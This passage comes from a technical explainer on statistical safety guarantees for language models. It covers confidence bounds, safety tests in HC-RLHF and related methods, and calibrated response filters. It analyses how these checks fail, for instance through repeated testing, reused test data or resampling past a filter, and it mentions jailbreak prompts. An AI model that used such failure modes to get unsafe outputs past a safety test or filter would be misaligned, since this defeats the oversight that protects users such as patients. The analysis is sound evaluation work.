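The range is also harder to know than the example suggests. The last layer of a cost model can usually output any number, and future scores can exceed the highest score in a sample. A developer can impose a range by clipping, which means replacing each score outside the range with the nearest endpoint. Raising very low scores to a floor is safe because it can only increase the average. Lowering high scores to a ceiling reduces the average and hides how bad the worst responses are, so the guarantee applies only to the clipped scores.

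Another option is to label each response by whether its cost is above a chosen threshold, then count those above it. This doesn't require the costs to fall within a fixed range or follow a normal distribution. In comparisons with Safe RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues' cost model classed 97% to 99% of their models' responses as safe. If 80 out of 4,000 responses scored above the threshold, the exact binomial upper bound on the true share above it would be about 2.3% at 90% confidence. That bound still depends on the choice of threshold and the accuracy of the cost model.

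### Where the t bound breaks

The t bound estimates its margin of error from the spread of the sample. This fails when the sample misses the rare responses that produce most of the spread.

Suppose that a model gives an unsafe response to one prompt in a thousand, and the developer has set a limit of one in two thousand, or 0.05%. The model is unsafe by this standard, because its risk is twice the limit. The developer tests it on 300 prompts, with yes-or-no labels and δ = 10%. The probability that the test contains no unsafe response at all is

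0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

In that case every label is 0, so the average and the standard deviation are both zero. The t bound on the risk is then also zero, and the model passes. The developer accepted a 10% chance of approving an unsafe model, but the real chance is 74%.

The other three bounds do not have this flaw. The table shows the value of each bound for the 4,000 costs and for 300 labels that are all "safe", with δ at 10% in both cases.

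| Bound | Assumption about the scores | 4,000 costs (must be ≤ 0) | 300 safe labels (must be ≤ 0.05%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | The average is approximately normal | −0.14 | 0% |
| Empirical Bernstein | Known range | −0.03 | 2.3% |
| Hoeffding | Known range | +0.31 | 6.2% |
| Exact binomial | Yes-or-no labels | Does not apply | 0.76% |

The exact binomial bound is the tightest of the three valid bounds for the labels, but at 0.76% it is still about fifteen times the 0.05% limit. The test should therefore return No Solution Found, because 300 prompts are far too few to support a limit that low. There is little reason to use the t bound for yes-or-no labels when an exact bound is easy to compute.

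For learned costs, the t bound is often reasonable. Its error depends mainly on skew, meaning how far the distribution stretches to one side. With 4,000 scores and a skewness of 2 (a long tail towards harmful responses), a standard correction gives a real error rate of about 10.4% instead of 10%. The approximation becomes poor if a few responses with very high costs determine whether the average is above the threshold. A sample of costs may not reveal this, for the same reason that 300 safe labels don't.

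Thomas and colleagues defend approximate bounds because bounds that hold for every distribution can require an impractical amount of data, and because medical researchers routinely use Student's t-test even in high-risk work. They ask researchers to state their assumptions clearly so that users can judge whether to accept them. A hospital that expects rare but severe errors has good reason to reject the t-test's assumption that the sample mean is approximately normally distributed.

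### Trying again after a failed test

A developer whose model fails will usually want to change something and test again. Each new attempt is another chance for an unsafe model to pass. Suppose that ten unsafe candidates take ten independent tests, each with δ = 10%. The probability that at least one passes can be as high as

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A developer who stops at the first passing test and reports only that one would claim 90% confidence for a process that can approve an unsafe model 65% of the time.

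This worst case assumes that every candidate is only just over the limit. In the example with 4,000 costs, a model with a true average of +0.1 would pass the t test less than once in 2,000 attempts. The unsafe models that pass repeated testing are therefore mostly only slightly unsafe, at least when the bound is reliable.

A developer who reads the failed responses and trains the next model to avoid them has turned the test prompts into training data. If the same prompts are used to test the new model, it may do well on them but no better on others, and the proof no longer applies because the candidate depends on the test data. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* therefore says that after No Solution Found, the next run must use entirely new data in its safety test.

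Fresh data makes each test valid by itself, but it doesn't reduce the 65% chance of at least one wrongful approval, which was calculated for ten independent tests. To keep that chance at or below δ, the developer also has to divide δ among the attempts. With ten planned attempts and an overall δ of 10%, each test would use 1%. The overall chance is then at most the sum of the ten chances, or 10%. A developer who doesn't know how many attempts to expect can use δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second, and so on, since the total never exceeds δ.

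Dividing δ is enough even without fresh data if the developer learns nothing from each test except whether the model passed, and stops at the first pass. The developer then reaches a third candidate, for example, only after two failures in a row. All ten candidates could therefore have been written down before the first test, so the test data had no influence on any of them. This reasoning no longer holds once anyone sees a score or a failed response. An outside tester could enforce the condition by holding the prompts and reporting only "pass" or "fail".

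The effect of dividing δ depends on the bound. When δ is 1% instead of 10%, the t bound in the example rises from −0.14 to −0.09 and the model still passes, but the empirical Bernstein bound rises from −0.03 to +0.05 and the model fails. For a 1% limit on yes-or-no labels, a test with no failures needs 459 prompts instead of 230. Using fresh data for each test instead can widen the margin much more. Splitting the 4,000 prompts among ten tests would leave 400 for each, and the t bound's margin at 1% would be about 0.35, compared with 0.11 for the full set.

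UMass Amherst's tutorial lists the reuse of test data as an open problem and names two possible approaches. One is the reusable holdout, which adds noise to the answers a developer gets from the test data, so repeated queries reveal less about particular examples. The other is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability 1 − δ, however long the test continues. The betting method can produce a confidence sequence because the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

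A confidence sequence helps most when the candidate stays the same. If the bound is still slightly too high after 300 prompts, the developer can add more prompts and check again without dividing δ. Doing this with an ordinary t test or binomial bound would be another form of repeated testing. A confidence sequence alone does not allow the developer to test a new candidate on the old prompts.

### When no model is the safe answer

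The guarantee counts No Solution Found as safe by definition. Whether that is reasonable depends on what happens after the algorithm returns it. Thomas and colleagues say it suits applications where another way of making decisions is already in place. In their diabetes simulation, the patient kept the existing dosing rule until the algorithm had enough evidence for a change, which took one to five months of data. They acknowledge that their framework may not suit applications that require a decision other than No Solution Found.

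Chittepu and colleagues let the practitioner decide what to do after a failed test, including going back to a base model, which has not necessarily passed any test. For one model family, they had a language model judge responses to 100 unseen prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's responses more harmless than those of the earlier fine-tuned model in 85% of cases and less harmless in 7%. A developer who released the earlier model after a failed test could easily replace a slightly unsafe model with a much worse one, and the run would still be a success under the theorem's definition.

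The *Advanced Topics* tutorial describes a different constraint, which compares a new model with the current one and can make the fallback safe by definition. For each test case, each model's output is labeled 1 if it is undesirable and 0 if it isn't, and the score is the new model's label minus the current model's. The average score is above zero only if the new model causes undesirable outcomes more often. If the test fails and the developer keeps the current model, the difference is zero. The procedure therefore increases the rate of harm with probability at most δ, but it doesn't show that the current rate is acceptable.

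For a hospital with no existing system, the fallback might be a nurse on the telephone or a page that tells patients to call their doctor. Sending a routine prescription question to a person takes time but is probably safe. If someone in a mental-health crisis writes at three in the morning and nobody is on duty, having no model could be more harmful than having one that slightly exceeds its limit. The harm score in the safety test measures only the candidate's responses, so it leaves out the harm from giving no response.

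Because the guarantee doesn't limit wrongful rejections, an algorithm that always returns No Solution Found satisfies the constraint. Thomas and colleagues point this out and use a separate measure of usefulness to rule out such an algorithm. Wrongful rejections are also common when a model's true average cost is just below the threshold. In the example with 4,000 costs, a model with a true average of −0.05 meets the threshold of 0 but would fail the t test about 59% of the time.

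A No Solution Found result does not include a reason. The candidate may be unsafe, the test may be too small, or no useful model may be able to meet the limit. UMass Amherst's tutorial lists the lack of a reason as another open problem. An average score well above the limit suggests a problem with the model, while an average just below it suggests that the sample was too small. But if the developer designs a new candidate in response to the scores, the same data can no longer provide a valid test of it.

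## Training a model to pass the safety test

The safety test only accepts or rejects candidates, so a useful procedure also needs a way to train candidates that are likely to pass. These candidates must stay below the limit by more than the test's margin for sampling error while remaining as helpful as possible. Chittepu and colleagues train them by tightening the training limit from Safe RLHF, an earlier method.

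### The limit in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues started from a stricter goal than the one they trained for. They wanted the model with the highest average reward among those whose every response, to every prompt, has a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning has no easy way to enforce a limit on every possible response, so they limited the average instead:

maximise the average reward, subject to average cost ≤ τ

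The limit τ can also be written as −d, where d is an offset. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty also keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the one from the previous training stage.

Training then turns the limit into a price. It maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost − τ)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of harm in units of reward. Dai and colleagues update the model and the multiplier in turn. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, gives an update rule of this form:

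ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · (average cost − τ)

Here α is a step size, and a moving average of recent costs stands in for the true average. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and the average cost is 0.5 above the limit, λ rises by about 5%. When the average falls below the limit, λ falls and training gives more weight to helpfulness again.

### Why good training ends at the limit

This price adjustment pulls the average cost towards the limit from both sides. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a 2026 paper with the same first author as HC-RLHF, works out where it ends. For a fixed λ, the best model multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by

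exp((reward − λ × cost)/β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly training penalises distance from the reference model. Raising λ never raises the average cost. If the best value of λ is above zero, the average cost of the best model is exactly τ.

In an invented example with β = 1, the reference model is equally likely to answer any prompt in detail, with a reward of 2 and a cost of +1, or cautiously, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. With λ = 0, the best model gives the detailed answer 88% of the time, and its average cost is 0.76. With λ = 1, it gives each answer half the time, and its average cost is 0. If τ is 0, training should stop there, since more caution would only reduce the reward.

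A model whose true average is exactly at the limit passes the t test with probability δ. If δ is 10%, the model fails nine times out of ten, even though it meets the limit. To pass nine times out of ten with 4,000 test prompts, it needs a true average about 0.04 standard deviations below the limit. Half of that gap covers the test's margin, and the other half allows for an unlucky sample.

### How HC-RLHF builds in a margin

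Chittepu and colleagues therefore train under a stricter constraint:

mean cost + K(δ) × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ

This has the same form as the condition in the t test, where the multiplier is t/√n_s for a test with n_s prompts. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 10%, it is 1.28/√4,000, or about 0.02. Using this number for K would have two problems. The first is that training estimates costs from small batches, which are noisier than the final test. Training also adjusts the model many times on the same pool of prompts, so a low cost there may partly reflect luck or overfitting. Chittepu and colleagues describe this as a multiple comparisons problem and use a larger value:

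K(δ) = 4 · t_B/√B + 2 · t_s/√n_s

B is the batch size in each training step, and t_B and t_s are the t values for the two sample sizes. The factor of 2 has a natural interpretation, because a model twice the test's margin below the limit passes with a probability of about 1 − δ. The factor of 4 has no similar derivation. Chittepu and colleagues report that these two factors balanced safety and helpfulness well in their experiments.

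They trained on four GPUs, each handling 16 prompts per step with two responses to each prompt. If B counts all 128 responses,

K = 4 × 0.114 + 2 × 0.020 ≈ 0.50

The margin used in training is about 25 times the 0.02 that the final test requires. If the costs have a standard deviation of 3 and τ is 0, the training target is an average cost of −1.5, but a model passes the test with any measured average below about −0.06.

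The value of K depends on what B counts, which the formula leaves open to interpretation:

| What B counts | B | K |
|---|---|---|
| Responses on one GPU | 32 | 0.97 |
| Prompts on all four GPUs | 64 | 0.69 |
| Responses on all four GPUs | 128 | 0.50 |
| Recent costs that the GPUs pool for their estimates | 1,024 | 0.20 |

Even the smallest of these is ten times the margin in the test. With B at 128, the size of the test has little effect on K. A test with only 300 prompts would raise K from 0.50 to 0.60, while the margin in the test would grow from 0.02 to 0.07.

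A large margin can greatly reduce the reward. In the example with two answers, a K of 0.5 lowers the average cost from 0 to −0.45 and the average reward from 1 to 0.55. A K of 0.04 would give an average reward of 0.96, and the model would still pass about nine times out of ten. Real training is much noisier, so some extra margin is sensible, but Chittepu and colleagues do not show that the margin has to be this large.

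The guarantee comes from the held-out test and does not depend on K, but a poorly chosen K produces models that either fail too often or are more cautious than necessary.

### What the margin changes in training

The new constraint contains the standard deviation of the cost, which changes as the model changes. Training therefore has to know how each response affects the spread as well as the average. Write μ for the mean cost, S for its standard deviation and E[·] for an average over the model's responses. Then

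S = √(E[C²] − μ²)

and its gradient with respect to the model's weights is

∇S = (∇E[C²] − 2μ∇E[C])/(2S)

The gradient of any such average is the average of the same quantity times the gradient of the response's log-probability. Collecting the terms gives ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward:

R̂ = r̃ − λC − λK · (C² − 2μC)/(2S)

where r̃ is the usual reward, including the penalty for distance from the reference model.

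The final formula in Chittepu and colleagues' derivation has μ instead of S in the last denominator. The lines above it have S, so this is almost certainly a misprint, but it would matter if someone copied it into code. A model that meets a limit of zero has a negative μ, which would turn the penalty on spread into a bonus. If μ were close to zero, the term would become very large.

Completing the square in the last term gives C² − 2μC = (C − μ)² − μ². The constant μ² doesn't affect the direction of training, so the extra penalty grows with the squared distance between a response's cost and the average. The table shows the total penalty relative to an average response, for λ = 1, K = 0.5, μ = −1.5 and S = 3.

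| Cost of the response | Penalty on the mean alone | Penalty on the mean and spread |
|---|---|---|
| −13.5 | −12 | 0 |
| −7.5 | −6 | −3 |
| −1.5 (average) | 0 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 10.5 | 12 | 24 |

A response four standard deviations more harmful than average receives twice the usual penalty, which is useful if rare, severe errors are the main concern. But a response four standard deviations less harmful than average gets no advantage for it. Below −7.5, making a response less harmful increases its penalty, because the standard deviation grows with distance from the average in either direction. A 2026 method called RAD, from the same first author, instead constrains the whole distribution of costs.

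Computing the modified reward also requires current estimates of μ and S. Each GPU keeps its 256 most recent costs, and the four GPUs pool them, so the estimates cover about the last eight training steps. Chittepu and colleagues then update the model with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. They use two responses per prompt, and the method compares them and makes the one with the higher modified reward more likely.

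### Results against Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights. They first fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and then compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF.

HC-RLHF scored clearly higher for helpfulness on the learned reward model. On prompts where both methods gave a safe response, it had the higher reward 70% of the time for Llama and 92% for Qwen2.5. These scores are weak evidence of helpfulness, however, because training had optimised the models for the same reward.

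For a more independent check, they had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini compare pairs of responses to 100 unseen prompts. They varied the order of the two responses, since language models used as judges can favour a response because of its position.

| Model and question | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | HC-RLHF loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, more helpful | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, more harmless | 46% | 25% | 29% |
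| Qwen2.5-3B, more helpful | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more harmless | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The advantage in helpfulness is hard to explain by luck in the choice of prompts. If the methods were equally good, gaps this large would appear less than 1% of the time. The evidence on harmlessness is weaker, since gaps as large as those observed would appear about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen2.5. These calculations treat each trained model as fixed, but another training run with the same settings could give a better or worse model.

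The clearest gain is in helpfulness, which is odd because HC-RLHF imposes a stricter limit than Safe RLHF, and a stricter limit cannot raise the best achievable value of the training objective. Something else probably contributed, possibly the optimiser. Safe RLHF normally uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs an additional model and careful tuning, while Chittepu and colleagues describe their leave-one-out method only for HC-RLHF. If their Safe RLHF models used PPO, the comparison changes both the limit and the optimiser. A run of HC-RLHF with K = 0 would separate the two effects, but they don't report one.

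They also tested the models on prompts from the public Safe RLHF code, which cover eight categories such as crime, insults, privacy and physical harm. For Llama, the judge preferred HC-RLHF's response on 28% of these prompts and Safe RLHF's on 17%, and the rest were ties. None of the categories covers clinical or legal errors, and the judge's instructions for this test focused on prejudice, lawfulness, insults, pornography and privacy.

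### The evidence for the guarantee

HC-RLHF met all five thresholds in the comparison, and Safe RLHF missed the strictest two, −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues report only whether each model met each threshold, so their results don't show whether Safe RLHF missed narrowly or by a lot.

They also don't make clear whether they retrained Safe RLHF for each threshold. The standard version uses a limit of 0. A single model with an average cost of −8 would have met the first three thresholds and missed the last two, which matches their results. If they did use a single model trained with the standard limit, it wasn't trained to meet the two thresholds it missed.

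The 30 runs that produced no unsafe model used Qwen2-1.5B, data sets of 1,000 samples and a threshold of 0. Every candidate passed the safety test, probably because that threshold was too easy to meet. In the comparison with Safe RLHF, the cost model classed 98% to 99% of the responses from Qwen2-1.5B as safe. If the costs roughly followed a bell curve, the average was more than two standard deviations below zero. The training constraint required a margin of only about half a standard deviation, and the safety test required far less. Almost any valid test and many invalid ones would pass such a model.

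A harder check would take little extra work. Researchers could take one finished model, measure its average cost on a very large set of fresh prompts, and set τ slightly below that average, so that the model just breaks the limit. They could then run the safety test 1,000 times, each time with 4,000 new prompts. If δ is 10%, the model should pass about 100 times. If it passed 200 times, the t bound would be too optimistic for these costs. To check the whole procedure, researchers could train many candidates with K close to zero, so that some exceed the limit and the test has to reject them.

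No one seems to have independently replicated HC-RLHF yet. The 2026 paper on Lagrangian reward augmentation returns to limiting the expected cost and does not use a held-out test.

### A guarantee against the starting model

Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement (POSTPI), an algorithm by Tse and colleagues, compares a new policy with an initial one instead of setting an absolute limit. The user supplies the initial policy, a confidence level of 1 − δ and a data set of human preferences. The probability that POSTPI returns a policy worse than the initial one is at most δ.

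"Worse" here refers to the true reward, which the algorithm never observes. POSTPI's claim would therefore still be about the true reward even if a learned reward model were wrong. HC-RLHF's claim is about the scores of a learned cost model, so it can be true but useless if that model is wrong.

Such a claim needs an assumption that connects people's choices to the true reward. If people consistently preferred confident answers to correct ones, as a patient comparing two explanations of a test result might, no amount of preference data could reveal that bias. The guarantee is also only relative to an existing model. If the true reward combines helpfulness and harmlessness, a new model could improve overall while doing more harm.

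POSTPI builds on earlier work in which the algorithm had access to the rewards. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user choose a minimum level of performance, and their algorithm returns a policy that falls below it with probability at most δ. Tse and colleagues use the initial policy's performance as the minimum, and they use preferences instead of observed rewards.

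The researchers support the theory with experiments in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated control tasks, and report that POSTPI reliably provides its guarantee there. A simulator suits this test because they know the true reward and can count how often the algorithm returns a worse policy. Nobody has a true reward function for medical advice, so a similar experiment with a language model would have to rely on human judgment or another imperfect measure to determine which model was better.

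### What a fixed penalty certifies

Pandit and colleagues call their method Certifiable Safe-RLHF, but what it certifies is very different. They replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is above a limit d. Training maximises

average reward − λ · max(average cost − d, 0)

Their theorem applies to a model that maximises this expression exactly. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and λ is at least R_max/ε, then by the theorem the model's average cost is at most d + ε, and its reward is at least as high as that of the best model that meets the limit.

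The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the optimal model's average cost were above d + ε. Its penalty would then be larger than λε, which is at least R_max, so the value of the whole expression would be below zero. The best model within the cost limit has no penalty, so its value is its average reward, which is at least zero according to the proof. The first model therefore could not be optimal.

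This last step fails if rewards can be negative, which the theorem allows. Suppose the only response within the limit has a reward of −R_max, and another response has a reward of R_max but exceeds the limit by 1.5ε. With λ = R_max/ε, the harmful response has a value of −0.5 R_max and the safe one has a value of −R_max. The optimal model therefore gives the harmful response and exceeds the limit by more than ε. Doubling the penalty to 2R_max/ε fixes the proof.

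Even the repaired theorem applies only to an optimal model. Training adjusts billions of weights in small steps, based on noisy samples, and nobody can confirm that it has found the optimum. The theorem also leaves out the penalty for distance from the reference model, which the practical objective includes. Finally, the proof has no δ because it is about the training objective and, unlike the safety test in HC-RLHF, doesn't use data from the finished model.

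The bound can be very loose at practical settings as well. Pandit and colleagues don't use R_max when they choose λ, and they describe their usual value as moderate. In one experiment they tried a high value of 30, which moved all responses into the safe region but made many of them less helpful. If R_max were 10, the repaired bound with λ = 30 would allow the average cost to exceed d by 0.67. Their costs lie between 0 and 1, so with d at 0.5 the bound would allow any average cost.

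The experimental evidence is more persuasive than the theorem. People compared responses to 1,172 prompts and judged Certifiable Safe-RLHF more harmless than Safe RLHF on 677 and less harmless on 455. Pandit and colleagues also trained models with all four combinations of cost model and training objective, and human evaluators labelled the responses:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
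|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Changing multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Certifiable Safe-RLHF | Changing multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Certifiable Safe-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new cost model, which learns from yes-or-no labels, helped more than the new objective, and the two together helped far more than either alone. The prompts came from the same curated collection as the cost model's training data, which may have given the cost model an advantage.

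On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data, Pandit and colleagues found that the baseline Safe RLHF cost model labelled 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe. Its overall accuracy was 58%, while Dai and colleagues reported between 85% and 96% for their own cost models. Pandit and colleagues may have used a different version or cut-off. The gap is unexplained, so comparisons that rely on this cost model could exaggerate the improvement.

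Training with a fixed penalty also requires a margin. In the earlier example with two answers, any fixed penalty above 1 gives the best model an average cost of exactly 0, so that model would still fail the t test nine times out of ten. A developer who wanted to combine the two methods would have to set d below the real limit in training, then test the finished model on held-out prompts. For instance, Pandit and colleagues' cost model classed 14 of their model's responses to 120 unseen jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training) as unsafe, a measured rate of 12%. If the 120 were a random sample of such prompts, the exact binomial bound would show with 90% confidence that the true rate, as judged by the same cost model, is at most about 16%.

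## Filtering a fixed model's responses at a calibrated threshold

A developer can also leave the model as it is and control which of its responses reach the user. A filter gives each response a harm score and releases the response if the score is below a threshold. Otherwise the system draws another response or abstains, meaning it declines to answer or passes the prompt to a person. The model's weights stay the same, so a hospital can filter a model it rents from a vendor.

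The score can come from a cost model, a safety classifier or the model's own stated confidence. Clinicians label the model's responses to a calibration set of prompts, and the developer counts how many unsafe responses each threshold would have released. An inaccurate score makes the filter block many safe responses, but the guarantee still holds because it depends on the labels.

In the simplest version, with one response per prompt, the same labels can be used for every threshold, because changing the threshold affects which responses are released but not their text.

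### From a list of thresholds to one choice

It is tempting to pick the loosest threshold whose measured rate of unsafe responses is below the limit. With hundreds of thresholds to choose from, the measured rate will usually end up just under the limit, and the true rate will then be above it about half the time. *Learn then Test* sets out a procedure that avoids this:

1. Write down a list of thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
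2. For each threshold, compute a p-value, which is the probability of releasing so few unsafe responses if the true risk were exactly α.
3. Compare the p-values with δ, after correcting for the number of thresholds.
4. Use any threshold that passes, usually the most permissive. If none passes, release nothing.

With yes-or-no labels, the p-value is at most δ exactly when the binomial upper bound from the safety test is at most α, so a developer can use either. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes meets the limit. The developer can therefore compare the passing thresholds on the same data, for example by how useful patients found the answers, without weakening the guarantee.

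The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, tests each threshold at δ divided by the number of thresholds. This makes safe thresholds harder to certify when the list is long. Fixed-sequence testing usually has more power to certify them. The developer tests the thresholds in order, from strictest to loosest, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure.

The procedure does not need to divide δ among the thresholds because it tests them in order and stops at the first failure. It can approve an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly passes the first one in the list that truly breaks the limit, which happens with probability at most δ. This argument does not cover retraining a model until it passes, because that process stops at the first success. The proof requires only that the order be chosen without using the calibration data.

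The earlier method of Bates and colleagues also finds the most permissive safe threshold, but it assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the risk. *Learn then Test* drops this assumption and also covers filters with several settings. In one experiment, an image classifier had two settings, one for rejecting unfamiliar images and one for how many possible labels to give. With δ at 10%, a more general form of fixed-sequence testing exceeded the limits in 10% of the random data splits, which is about the promised rate. HC-RLHF had no failures in its 30 runs.

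The list can contain things other than thresholds. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applies high-confidence bounds to a set of candidate prompts, the instructions that a developer places before the user's question. The method returns the prompts whose risk is below the limit with high probability, and the developer chooses among them. This also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it requires more labelling than a threshold does because each prompt produces different responses.

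### An example with 1,000 labelled prompts

Suppose clinicians have labelled the responses to 1,000 prompts, and the developer has set α at 2% and δ at 5%. The filter has four possible thresholds. An abstention counts as safe, so the risk is the share of all prompts that get an unsafe response.

| Threshold | Unsafe responses released | Measured rate | Upper confidence bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
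| Strictest | 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% | Passes |
| Second | 6 | 0.6% | 1.2% | Passes |
| Third | 14 | 1.4% | 2.2% | Fails |
| Loosest | 30 | 3.0% | 4.0% | Not tested |

The developer stops at the third threshold and uses the second. The third threshold's measured rate is well below 2%, but a filter with a true risk of exactly 2% would release 14 or fewer unsafe responses about 10% of the time, twice the allowed δ.

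A threshold passes this test if it releases at most 12 unsafe responses. The Bonferroni correction would lower that maximum to 10 for four thresholds and to 4 for 1,000, while fixed-sequence testing would still allow 12 for 1,000.

### A looser filter with a guarantee on average

Conformal risk control, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, would choose the third threshold. It uses the loosest threshold that satisfies

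n/(n + 1) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration prompts and B is the largest possible loss on one prompt. With yes-or-no labels, B is 1 and the left side is the number of unsafe responses plus one, divided by n + 1. For the third threshold this is 15/1,001, or about 1.5%, and for the loosest it is 3.1%. The rule would accept up to 19 unsafe responses, compared with 12 for fixed-sequence testing.

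The proof adds the next user's prompt to the calibration set. If the developer knew this prompt's label, they could choose the loosest threshold with an average loss of at most α over all 1,001 prompts. The next prompt is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its expected loss at that threshold would be at most α. The developer doesn't know the label, so the rule uses the worst possible loss for that prompt, which makes the threshold at least as strict. If a stricter threshold never increases the loss, the expected loss is still at most α.

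This in-expectation guarantee allows the third threshold even though the data cannot rule out a true risk of 2.2% there. A vendor that calibrates a separate filter for each of 200 similar hospitals might accept this, since the average risk over the hospitals should stay near or below 2%. A single hospital has more reason to prefer the second threshold.

The proof also fails if a stricter threshold can increase the loss on some prompts. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit was set for it. They fix this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this fix with a milder one that adjusts only the average loss, but its guarantee holds only as the size of the calibration set approaches infinity.

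*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives a more general proof in two steps. It shows that the choice of threshold is stable when the loss never rises with strictness, and that stability is enough to control the expected loss. Other stable rules can therefore have a similar guarantee.

### Risk among the prompts that get an answer

Counting abstentions as safe can make a useless filter look good. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 5% of prompts, and a filter releases a random 30% of those responses, safe and unsafe alike. Then 1.5% of all prompts get an unsafe response, which meets a 2% limit. But an answer that reaches a patient still has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the same as without the filter.

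The risk among answered prompts equals the risk over all prompts divided by the share of prompts answered. In the example with 1,000 prompts, suppose the system answers only 500 at the second threshold. Six unsafe responses out of 500 is a measured rate of 1.2%, and the upper confidence bound is about 2.4%. The developer can claim that at most 2% of all prompts get an unsafe response, but not that at most 2% of the answers are unsafe.

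More labels would help. If clinicians labelled 2,000 prompts and the rates stayed the same, 12 of the 1,000 answers released at the second threshold would be unsafe, with a bound of about 1.9%. However, fixed-sequence testing might never reach that threshold. If a fifth of the prompts are answered at the strictest threshold, 4 of those 400 answers would be unsafe. The bound would be about 2.3%, so the procedure would stop there. Starting at the strictest threshold is cautious when the risk covers all prompts, but it can be a poor choice when only answered prompts count, because it leaves so little data.

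A developer can get around this in several ways. In an image-classification experiment, *Learn then Test* leaves out thresholds with fewer than 25 answers. It also lets a developer start at several points in the list and divide δ among them. In this example, even two starting points would be too many, because 12 unsafe responses among 1,000 answers fail the test at a δ of 2.5%. The developer would have to start at the second threshold alone and use separate data to choose it.

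In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested how many small models could qualify for this kind of high-confidence guarantee. Eleven open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The system gave the answer if the confidence was above a threshold and otherwise passed the question to a person. The guarantee limits the share of given answers that are wrong, which is not a measure of harm.

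Each model had 200 calibration questions from each of two tests: ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions. With δ at 5%, only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test met a limit of 20% wrong answers:

| Model | Test | Questions answered | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
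| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No combination met a limit of 10%, although the best model was wrong only about 8% of the time. This is mostly because the calibration set was small. Shen divides δ by the number of distinct confidence levels, which averaged about 20. With δ divided by 20, a model that answered all 200 questions could meet a 10% limit only if it got at most 8 (4%) wrong.

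The models' confidence was also a poor indicator of whether their answers were right. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance. It received no guarantee even at 20%, while Qwen2.5-7B received one with a slightly lower accuracy of 87.9%. This difference may be due to luck, because there were so few calibration questions.

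An in-expectation guarantee for answered prompts is harder to get than it looks. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier rule that keeps a running total. Each wrong answer that the filter accepts adds 1 − α to the total, and each correct answer it accepts subtracts α. The rule picks the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower.

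A lucky run of correct answers can pull the total down, and the rule searches for such runs. For one artificial distribution with 25 calibration cases and a limit of 20%, Wang and colleagues calculated an expected error rate of 20.8% among accepted answers, which disproves the general guarantee.

Their repair first uses separate labels to find a threshold that meets the limit with some margin. It then uses the final calibration set to loosen this threshold by a restricted amount. The guarantee still holds only in expectation, averaged over possible final calibration sets. The theorem's confidence level of 1 − δ covers only the first step, which estimates the margin.

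On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the first threshold accepted 67% of the answers from Qwen2.5-32B. The repaired rule accepted 78%, and 7.8% of those were wrong, below the 20% limit. Versions of *Learn then Test* accepted more answers than the repaired rule in 51 of 60 experimental settings, even though they give a stronger guarantee, which holds with high confidence for the threshold in use.

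### Drawing more than one response

Resampling can produce a good response when the first was bad by chance, but it also gives unsafe responses more chances to pass the filter. In a hypothetical example, a model responds unsafely to a prompt 99% of the time, and the filter passes 5% of unsafe responses and 90% of safe ones. With a single draw, the user gets an unsafe response about 5% of the time and usually gets no answer. If the system draws up to 20 responses and releases the first that passes, the user gets an unsafe response about 59% of the time.

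Calibration must therefore include resampling. If the system will draw up to 20 responses in use, it must do the same for every calibration prompt, and clinicians must label each response that some threshold would release. Resampling also breaks conformal risk control's assumption that a stricter threshold never leads to a worse outcome. A stricter threshold might block a safe first response and release an unsafe second one with a lower harm score. *Learn then Test* still applies because it does not require this assumption.

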